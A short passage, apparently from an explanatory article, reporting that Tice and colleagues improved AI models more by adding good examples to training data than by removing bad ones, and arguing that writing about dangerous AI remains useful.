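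The findings also don't suggest that people should stop writing about dangerous AI. Tice and colleagues improved their models much more by adding good examples than by removing bad ones. Many of the good examples describe an AI that considers a harmful option and rejects it, and a writer can't describe that without mentioning the harm.
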